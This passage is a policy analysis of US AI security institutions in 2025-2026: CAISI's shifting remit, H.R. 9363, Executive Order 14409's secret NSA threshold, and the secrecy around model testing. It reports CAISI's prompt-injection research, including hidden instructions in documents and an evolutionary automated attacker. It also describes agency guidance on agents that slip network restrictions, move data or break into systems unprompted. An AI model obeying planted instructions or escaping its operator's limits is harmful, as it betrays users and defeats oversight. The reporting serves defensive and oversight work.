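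Lutnick also gave the agency trade policy tasks. It was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. In the same statement, he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security". He evidently wanted security tests without the restrictions that might follow from them, while an agency hoping to keep a dangerous model off the market would want those restrictions.

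The commercial tasks remained prominent. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, beginning with the spread of AI through the American economy and the adoption of American AI abroad. The other three were competition with China, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards. So CAISI's small staff had to divide its time between security and other work, even though its mandate was full of security language.

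The deletions on the American side came from the White House, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It is hard to see what an intelligence agency would gain from these deletions, which fit the administration's domestic politics much better.

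### Tests of Chinese models

The Action Plan also called for research on frontier models from China and, where appropriate, published evaluations of how far they follow Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. This led directly to tests, and by March 2026 CAISI had a programme of what NIST called "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models. One report compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with leading American ones and considered the possible effects on national security. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models advance the party's narratives.

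The American Action Plan's instruction to test Chinese models for state talking points called for a test of political bias, which the British government had just removed from its own institute's focus. The American government treated a model's political slant as a security matter when a rival state might be responsible for it. A slant with a domestic cause can mislead users just as badly, but the instruction covered only Chinese models.

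CAISI also examined how easily attackers can hijack an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by reading email and editing files. An attacker hides an instruction in a document and hopes the agent will follow it instead of the user's instructions. To study this, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

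CAISI then built an automatic attacker based on evolutionary search, which tries many versions of an attack, keeps the most effective ones, alters them and tries again. CAISI measures how much searching it takes to exploit each model. According to NIST, ordinary security tests often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, and a fixed list of attacks would not reveal the difference. The Chinese models proved more vulnerable than the American ones.

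That result is useful to a bank or hospital choosing a model, whatever the government's motive for the test. CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since its tasks include promoting the adoption of American AI. It has released improved code for the hijacking tests, so outsiders can check some of its work. NIST published its first experiments of this kind in January 2025, before Lutnick changed the remit, but the emphasis on comparing American models with Chinese ones is newer.

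### The May 2026 testing agreements

CAISI depends on agreements with developers to evaluate unreleased American models. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-deployment evaluations and "targeted research" into the capabilities and security of their models. NIST announced at the same time that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, so the new mandate also changed the terms for companies that had already agreed to work with the government. The web page with the announcement later disappeared.

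The newer agreements may differ in detail, but the best guide to their terms is NIST's description, two months earlier, of the memoranda CAISI then had with developers. Those memoranda gave CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. The parties shared results in confidence so that developers could improve their safeguards and CAISI could improve its methods. Companies also waived the terms of service that would otherwise stop testers from jailbreaking a model, or bypassing its safeguards.

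These terms do not allow CAISI to delay a release. A developer gets skilled testing and learns early what worries the government, and it can leave if the arrangement becomes a burden. It has less control over where the results go. One aim of the taskforce that CAISI leads is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space".

The dangers CAISI can test for also depend on which tests others have built. It has agreements with groups such as RAND, a policy research organisation, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. Such agreements can give it access to private benchmarks, which are sets of test problems kept from the public. If nobody has built a good test for a danger, adding that danger to the mandate may change little for some time.

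### What H.R. 9363 would write into law

Another commerce secretary could replace Lutnick's list, but Obernolte's bill would fix a similar one in law for five years. An earlier bill, from 2024, proposed a centre to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The official title of Obernolte's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, mentions evaluating AI systems but doesn't use those words.

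The table compares Lutnick's instructions with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text before the committee in June.

| Subject | Instructions of June 2025 | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Cyber, biological and chemical | Also radiological and nuclear threats, and risks to economic security |
| Evaluations of developers' models | Unclassified | Classified or unclassified |
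| Foreign systems | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | Capabilities, security flaws and harmful foreign activity |
| Standards | Help industry develop voluntary standards | The same, and assess whether developers adopt them |
| Foreign regulation of American AI | Guard against unnecessary burdens | No such duty |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Coordinate with them | Consult them |

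The power to conduct classified evaluations would probably matter most. CAISI could test a model against secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work. This would make its warnings more realistic but its results harder to share.

Security officials would also help decide which models the centre examines. The bill would have the centre publish a definition of a "covered" system, based on characteristics and capabilities that affect national or economic security. The centre would coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of CISA on this definition. Its director could also assess any other AI system he or she considered relevant. A future director could therefore study bias, though the bill would not require it.

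Several clauses protect developers. The centre would have no regulatory power, and no government in the United States could use information that a company gave it to regulate the company's related activities. Making that information public would require the company's consent. Terry Moe's theory predicts such concessions to groups that fear a regulator, although it is unclear from the clauses who asked for them.

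The committee's amendments widened the list beyond foreign threats to include standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and assessments of trends in AI research that AI systems carry out autonomously. All three proposals came from Democrats and passed by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew a further amendment on child safety assessments. The British government had used child protection as one of its main examples when it gave its institute a security remit, so "security" covers different risks in the two countries.

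The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. Its drafters had left open how much money the longer list of responsibilities would need. The text authorises $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million because he thought the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum, but he withdrew it.

The bill then stalled. By mid-September the House had voted on none of the committee's AI bills, though Obernolte thought they might come to the floor in December as one package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The package began as a wider draft that would also put CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January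 2027 (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the wider draft with Obernolte, was already reworking a related bill on frontier AI and might go ahead without him.

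Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a competing bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. It covers cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, much as H.R. 9363 does. But developers would have to give the NSA access before releasing a covered model, and they could generally release it only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

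### Loss of control as a security incident

Most of the dangers on these lists involve a person or a state with hostile intentions. An AI system could escape its operator's control without either, and people usually discuss that danger as a safety question. In October 2026, two security agencies and a civilian one (NSA, CISA and NIST) issued joint guidance on it, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

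The guidance consists of ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It covers what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. These limits may define the agent's task or ensure that people can oversee it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor a hostile outsider directed the agent to take it. The agencies thus applied cyber defence methods to incidents that involve no attacker.

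In its guidance, the NSA (2026) gave examples of agents that get around network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into other systems. An agent that does these things without instructions can cause the same damage as a spy, so it is natural for people who defend networks to treat it as a security threat. The NSA had a direct interest in the subject because it considered the guidance particularly important for those who protect military networks and defence contractors.

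However, the NSA does not seem to have started the work. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation from May (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), traced it to the Action Plan, which called for preparations to limit the damage to critical services or infrastructure if AI systems fail. Members of a NIST consortium also commented on the practices, ExecutiveGov reported. The joint authorship shows that the security agencies accepted loss of control as part of their business. This is weaker evidence that security demands redraw the mandate than if the agencies had forced the issue onto a civilian agenda.

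NIST's own plans cover more than control incidents. More than 400 people attended its May workshop on managing AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes harm from misuse and malfunction as well as attacks on AI systems. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering revising its main incident guide in two parts, one on cyber incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part could cover a system that gives wrong answers or makes unsafe decisions without having been attacked.

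## Who decides and who reports to whom

Since 2024, the officials who decide what American AI test results mean have changed more than the dangers evaluators test for. When the TRAINS taskforce started work in November 2024, a civilian institute chaired it and the NSA was one of several members. By June 2026, the NSA's director had the authority to decide when a model's cyber abilities made it a special case, and the Commerce Department could only advise. That autumn, according to press reports, the White House began managing some of Commerce's testers directly.

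### The taskforce loses its memorandum

The taskforce's members agreed to develop tests and assess risks together, and to run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The membership had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, though NIST did not name the new members. NIST also did not announce any power for the chair to overrule other agencies or give them orders. Even when its position was strongest, the civilian institute only coordinated the security agencies.

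The institute owed this position partly to President Biden. NIST presented the taskforce as a way to carry out a national security memorandum on AI that he had recently signed. In June 2026 Trump rescinded that memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He did not abolish the taskforce, but he assigned no tasks to it or to Commerce.

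Trump gave the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. The NSA's AI Security Center was to help form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology. These partnerships could include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff, and defences against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

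Commerce's absence is partly explained by the memorandum's focus, which is mainly AI that the military and intelligence agencies will use. It is natural for those agencies to decide how to test it. The partnerships are harder to explain this way, because CAISI already had testing agreements with leading developers and its own task of protecting American AI from adversaries. Two government partners could now ask a company to let them attack the same model.

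### What Order 14409 lays down

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA's director) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret way of measuring a model's cyber abilities. The three departments had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (through NIST's director). *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's guide for people considering government work, lists this consultation as NIST's only role in the order.

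The NSA's director sets the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and test scores have no consequence until he does. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. This list omits NIST, the government's measurement agency, which on paper can comment on the design of the test but has no say in the threshold.

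The order's wording leaves some doubt about how far his authority reaches. Read strictly, it lets him set the threshold, and a separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. Horizon and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* both take the order to mean that the NSA also decides whether individual models meet the threshold. The difference between these readings may matter little while the threshold is secret, because only someone who knows the threshold can apply it.

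The same three departments had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps select. Trump added that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. He gave up little by saying so because, as Just Security argues, courts would quickly have blocked a licensing scheme with no basis in a statute.

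### One model's route through the procedure

Suppose a company is training Heron, a fictional model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The table shows how the order would apply to Heron. The administration's finished framework may add details, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* criticized the lack of a published process.

| Step | Who acts | The NSA's part | NIST's part |
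|---|---|---|---|
| The government prepares its tests | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Helps develop the tests | Gives advice |
| The government sets the threshold | The NSA's director | Decides | None |
| The company asks whether Heron is covered | The company, if it wishes | Decides, on the usual reading | None |
| The government examines Heron for up to 30 days | Agencies that the order does not name | Likely to take part | Could take part, but has no assigned role |
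| Trusted partners receive Heron | The company, after choosing them with the government | No separate role | No separate role |
| Partners find and repair flaws | A Treasury-led clearinghouse coordinates the repairs | Advised on setting up the clearinghouse | None |
| Heron goes on general sale | The company | Cannot stop it under the order | Cannot stop it under the order |

The NSA has the most authority early in this process. Later, when Heron could reach the public, the company decides. If the company never asks whether Heron is covered, none of the steps that follow have to happen. The NSA director can argue for keeping the model off the market, but the order gives the director no way to enforce that.

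Just Security sees a greater risk in companies that cooperate. The 30 days precede the release to trusted partners, but the order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a date by which the public must get the model. A developer and the government could therefore agree to limit Heron to a small group indefinitely. The largest developers might welcome this if it protected them from competitors. It would give the NSA real control over the market, though shared with the White House and the companies.

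CAISI can also test Heron under its own agreement with the company. If CAISI finds that Heron would help someone make a dangerous virus, that finding does not make Heron a covered model, because only cyber abilities count. The order therefore does not put CAISI's biological and chemical work under a new authority. Even in cyber testing, the work may be less divided in practice than on paper. Horizon cites reporting that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations.

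Officials can also pressure developers by means outside the order. Horizon notes that in June, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. The department with the weakest position in Order 14409 had used a binding legal power over a model, a kind of power the order did not give the NSA. Trump's memorandum also directed security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to exceptions. It does not list refusing early access as a reason to end a contract, but a company with large defence contracts might still hesitate to refuse.

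The NSA is well placed to set the threshold because it has some of the government's best cyber specialists and knows from its own work which abilities would make a difference to a serious attacker. Publishing the threshold would reveal to foreign intelligence services what American officials consider hard. However, a company that disagrees with a secret threshold has little basis for challenging it. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, two law scholars who supported the procedure, acknowledged this drawback in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). They wrote that an NSA benchmark hidden from the public could help officials favour some companies over others when choosing trusted partners. They still preferred a formal procedure to one in which officials obtain models through private channels on terms that change from case to case.

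### How the May draft differed

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. The draft soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full text. The draft would have given the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order allows 30.

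The signed version also gave the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, a formal place in the discussions, but no vote on the threshold. The draft had left him out while including the director of NIST, who works for him. In the signed version, the three departments consult the secretary "through" the NIST director.

The clause that lets the NSA's director make the determination is the same in both versions. Industry objections led to a two-thirds cut in the access period, and Commerce regained its place in the hierarchy, but neither change reduced the NSA's authority. The ban on mandatory licensing was already in the draft, so it was not a late concession to the companies that complained.

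### The dispute over who evaluates

The order and the memorandum show who received which powers. The evidence about the argument behind them comes mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously and often had a stake in the outcome.

By early May, Commerce and the White House were running separate efforts. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that on the day Commerce announced its new testing agreements, people at leading AI companies said they were already cooperating with the White House effort, which involved the West Wing and the National Security Council. White House officials later told CAISI to take down its announcement while they finished the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report also published as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

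The Journal's sources described Order 14409 as a victory for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Both had wanted security to count for more when models were evaluated. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied on the record that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she did not say who was in charge of evaluations.

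The order's text supports part of the anonymous account. Bessent's department has a leading role in both the benchmark and the clearinghouse, although it had done little on AI policy before Mythos Preview. Cairncross has a right to be consulted at nearly every step. But the text cannot show that either man set out to weaken CAISI. A government in a hurry might have turned to the officials already dealing with the Mythos problem.

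Cairncross's post also makes the episode an imperfect example of security control. According to Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, written when the office was new, the National Cyber Director advises the president and coordinates other agencies but has no significant legal authority of his own, so he cannot force them to act. His instructions to CAISI therefore carry weight because he speaks for the president or because Commerce chooses to comply. His victory gave more influence to an official who works on security, but he works in the White House and does not run an intelligence agency.

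OpenAI representatives discussed CAISI's importance with administration officials, and Horizon reports that the company argued for keeping evaluation in a civilian agency. Companies had worked with CAISI's staff for years, whereas national-security officials might judge a model too risky and delay its release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and industry ally who had been Trump's AI adviser, instead objected to an overzealous testing process, whichever agency ran it.

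In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The order provides for access only to covered models. The NSA has some reason to ask for more, because nobody can tell whether a model is above the threshold without examining it. Still, developers can refuse, and the deputy director's statement does not show that the agency has the access it wants.

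Commerce remained involved after the June documents. Horizon observed a few weeks later that the department had become more central again. By October, CAISI had a role in the government's framework for testing models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

### CAISI's second set of managers

CNA, citing the website The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce and said CAISI's leadership had to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official, however, said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI jointly with him.

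Both accounts suit the people who gave them, since Commerce looks better if its secretary asked for help and the White House looks better if it stepped in to fix a problem. If the invitation did come in April, Lutnick began to share control of CAISI before Trump signed the order, perhaps with little resistance. Both officials spoke anonymously, and neither the White House nor Commerce could immediately be reached for comment.

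Two former officials described what sounds like a looser arrangement to the Associated Press in November, with only informal reporting to a White House office that the story did not identify. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages, or the planned transfer may have been scaled back to an informal one. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. CAISI formally remained in Commerce, with the head of NIST as its acting director.

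An informal reporting line can matter a good deal to a small office. Suppose a CAISI evaluator finds a serious weakness in a new model. NIST's director might want to investigate further, while Kratsios worries about slowing American companies and Cairncross wants the details kept from attackers. A single chain of command would make clear whose answer to follow, but when there are two, the person closer to the president will usually win, even if that authority is not written down. Outsiders may also find it harder to learn what happened, because the public cannot request the National Cyber Director's records under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Lawfare.

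Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, which is almost the opposite of domination by security agencies. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Either is possible under Kratsios and Cairncross, since Kratsios is responsible for science and technology and Cairncross for cyber policy, and the reports do not cover what happens when they disagree.

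### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump gave an intelligence official a leading role in overall AI policy by announcing a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton oversees the NSA and the other American intelligence agencies. The force is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

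Clayton has three vice chairs: Emil Michael, the defence department's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among the members. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Wiles, who would thus belong to a group that reports to her. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. None of these lists includes Lutnick, but none is presented as complete.

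Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The presence of Ferguson, whose commission protects consumers, is slight evidence against this view, as are the leaders' careers. Clayton had been Director of National Intelligence only since August and was previously a corporate lawyer, a financial regulator and a federal prosecutor, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Michael was once a senior executive at Uber and Kupor a venture capitalist, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

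The force's instructions are a better guide to what it will do than its members' biographies. According to the Journal, its charter has it review AI risks and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, then recommend improvements that agencies can make under their existing powers. Officials told the newspaper that risk would still be managed mainly through industry. Two weeks after the announcement, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the force as concentrating on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton stressed the danger of falling behind foreign rivals. An intelligence chief who wants American companies to be first has less reason to delay their models than one whose main concern is a dangerous leak.

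Reports of the charter mention no power to designate models or to direct CAISI. Clayton can bring the NSA's director and the other officials together, and his access to Trump may help him persuade them, but Order 14409 leaves the threshold to the NSA's director. Other departments have still begun to organise themselves around the force. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in October, partly to be the main point of contact with Clayton's, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

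The force has 120 days to report on the government's role in AI and on its risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline in early February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement. The administration can extend the force's work or hand its functions to an existing agency. In the second case, the choice of agency would matter, because the same duties would mean something different at NIST than at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

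The administration has left much of the checking to the companies. In a voluntary accord with Trump in September, leading developers promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams responsible. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that company representatives met government officials in early December to discuss the next steps. The companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee will judge whether they have kept to the accord. The reported plans give CAISI and the NSA no role in this.

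### The British institute's place in government

UK AISI has stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under a secretary of state who answers to Parliament. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their networks and is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. The nearest American equivalent would be a partnership between CAISI and the defensive side of the NSA, without an order giving the NSA's director the deciding vote.

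Peter Kyle, a civilian minister, changed the remit in February 2025 and explained the change in a public letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Security officials may have influenced what he wrote, but any influence went through a minister whom members of Parliament could question about bias or any other subject he had dropped.

Britain's security agencies also have a reason to leave the institute where it is. They reportedly got access to Mythos Preview through it, and they might lose such access if developers came to see the institute as a branch of GCHQ.

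The arrangement depends more on habit than on law. No statute protects UK AISI's place in the science department, so a prime minister could move it to the Cabinet Office or give GCHQ a veto over its work without an act of Parliament. Outsiders also can't easily tell how often the institute's scientists disagree with the National Cyber Security Centre about a model, or who gives way when they do.

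## Secrecy and the end of public reporting

Until the summer of 2026, CAISI published many of its findings online. A letter from Sen. Budd's office (2026) cites one of them, an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1 May. In early June, NIST still listed recent papers on subjects such as the statistics of AI testing. The White House then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

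Officials can silence a civilian laboratory with an instruction like that, without classifying anything. Its scientists can still discuss their results with one another and with other agencies. Classification also limits what colleagues in the same office may tell each other.

### Testing behind a clearance

To get a security clearance, an evaluator must undergo an investigation of matters such as debts, criminal record and foreign contacts, and sign a secrecy agreement. To see a particular document, the evaluator must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever controls the information agrees that the evaluator's job requires it. A cleared specialist in biological weapons, for example, has no automatic right to see the NSA's cyber threshold. An AI test result becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be, unlike some nuclear weapons information, which American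 law treats as secret from the moment it exists.

Staff have to handle a classified result in secure rooms and on separate computers. A report that quotes a classified figure is also classified, so a team with both cleared and uncleared members usually needs two versions.

Separating classified results from unclassified ones is hard because an unclassified score can help reveal a classified threshold. Suppose evaluators find that Heron, the fictional model, can break into 62 of 100 practice networks, and the secret threshold on the same test is 60. The whole team is allowed to know Heron's score, but only the cleared members are allowed to know the threshold. If officials announce that Heron is a covered frontier model, anyone who has seen the score can infer that the threshold is no higher than 62. If another model scores 55 and is not covered, the threshold must be above 55. Further scores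 and decisions can narrow the range, so officials have a reason to withhold even unclassified scores. That reason is weaker if the civilian and classified tests measure different skills.

Secrecy means fewer people can find mistakes. Heron may have broken into ten of the networks only because a technician had left a password in a file. A colleague who could read the test logs might notice this, and the corrected score of 52 would put Heron below the threshold. If the logs are classified, that colleague needs a clearance and permission to read them, and perhaps few specialists in testing language models have both. Outside scientists cannot repeat the test.

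### What people can learn about a secret threshold

Under Order 14409, a developer has to ask whether its model will be covered because it cannot calculate this in advance. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for AI companies, points out that the order does not explain how the benchmark will work. The government previously relied on the amount of computing power used in training, which a company can calculate itself.

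Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn how their own models score, although engineers without clearances may not be told the scores of models they built. Budd's letter adds that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, which gives the director some control over access to the results as well as over the threshold. A large developer that submits several models a year can still infer roughly where the threshold lies from the answers it gets. A new company has no such history, so the secrecy probably favours established developers.

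Outside researchers can test a model once it is public and compare it with others, but they cannot find out how officials chose the threshold or whether officials apply it consistently. If researchers find that two models have similar cyber abilities but only one went through the government's review, they cannot tell whether the NSA made a mistake, knew something they did not, or never saw the other model.

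Members of Congress can receive classified briefings without a clearance investigation, but most of their advisers need clearances, and a senator who learns the threshold in a briefing cannot debate it in public. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Lawmakers therefore depend on what the administration chooses to tell them.

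### From a deleted announcement to an unpublished framework

The retreat from public reporting began in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the White House had CAISI take down its announcement of the new testing agreements. The removal hid very little because the news was already out, but it took away the government's own description of what the companies had agreed to.

In June, Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing while the government carried out the order. The centre kept testing models and sharing its work with other agencies. The order's deadline for the framework was 1 August, but ABC News was still reporting in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The pause therefore seems to have lasted longer than the work given as the reason for it.

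Some results were still published. In July, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which CAISI had tested with UK AISI. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited this assessment in a letter to Howard Lutnick. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly left out their propaganda and censorship. Such results would be of little use to a hacker, so the fear of helping attackers does not explain the omission well. The AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to publish such results only "as appropriate", which left officials much discretion.

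Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration announced on 3 August that its framework for testing models before release was final, but published neither the document nor the measures it would use. The next day, people from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies went to Washington to review it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies could therefore comment on rules that independent researchers had not seen.

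The White House did not at first claim that the whole framework was classified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who told reporters that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the document was still evolving. The second is a fair reason to delay publication for a few weeks, but a weak one once officials are using the document to make decisions.

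Outsiders cannot easily tell how often they use it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even admit that one took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explained in September. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so, calling the process "productive".

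### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit organisation, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It wanted to know the programme's rules, who was taking part and how officials chose the trusted partners that receive a model early, but it did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

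In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to require release of the documents by 30 September. Two weeks later, it narrowed its request to the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the order.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found on its AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. The government did supply an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes.

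| Records withheld | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds claimed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and privilege |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and business confidentiality |

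The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the government's position in October is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the remark may have referred to only part of it. But the government also says it cannot release any part of the seven pages. This is surprising because the programme is voluntary and Trump had already published its main steps in his order.

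Dates in the index show that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework. The government cited the draft executive order as the programme's legal authority. The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

Cairncross's office issued the refusal on behalf of all four defendants. When the office was new, Lawfare described its records as outside the Act. The office has since proposed its own rules for handling requests, and it answered this one by claiming exemptions. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed a separate request and told The Daily Signal that the office had no executive privilege. The government is now claiming a privilege for presidential communications, among other grounds.

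Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. A judge could read the documents in private before deciding whether to order their release. American courts usually defer to officials on national security, so the framework may be harder to obtain than the draft order, for which the government claims only privilege. Protect Democracy did not ask for CAISI's reports in its lawsuit, so a victory would not restart them.

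### Letters from Congress

The first letter from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican, who on 26 June asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, so he evidently saw no conflict between a larger role for the NSA and public reports from CAISI.

In a letter of 4 August, five Democratic senators asked how officials judge a model's risk, whether independent experts can help with the benchmark, and how a company can appeal. The letter, released with *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, from Sen. Warner's office (2026), requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. If even he had to ask who was responsible for what,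 the secrecy was probably keeping information from Congress as well as foreign spies.

Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to explain why CAISI had been blocked from publishing. No answer to any of these letters seems to be public. The Democrats who will chair the committees from January will be able to issue subpoenas, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A subpoena is harder to ignore than a letter, although the administration could still resist handing over classified documents.

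### The case for keeping tests secret

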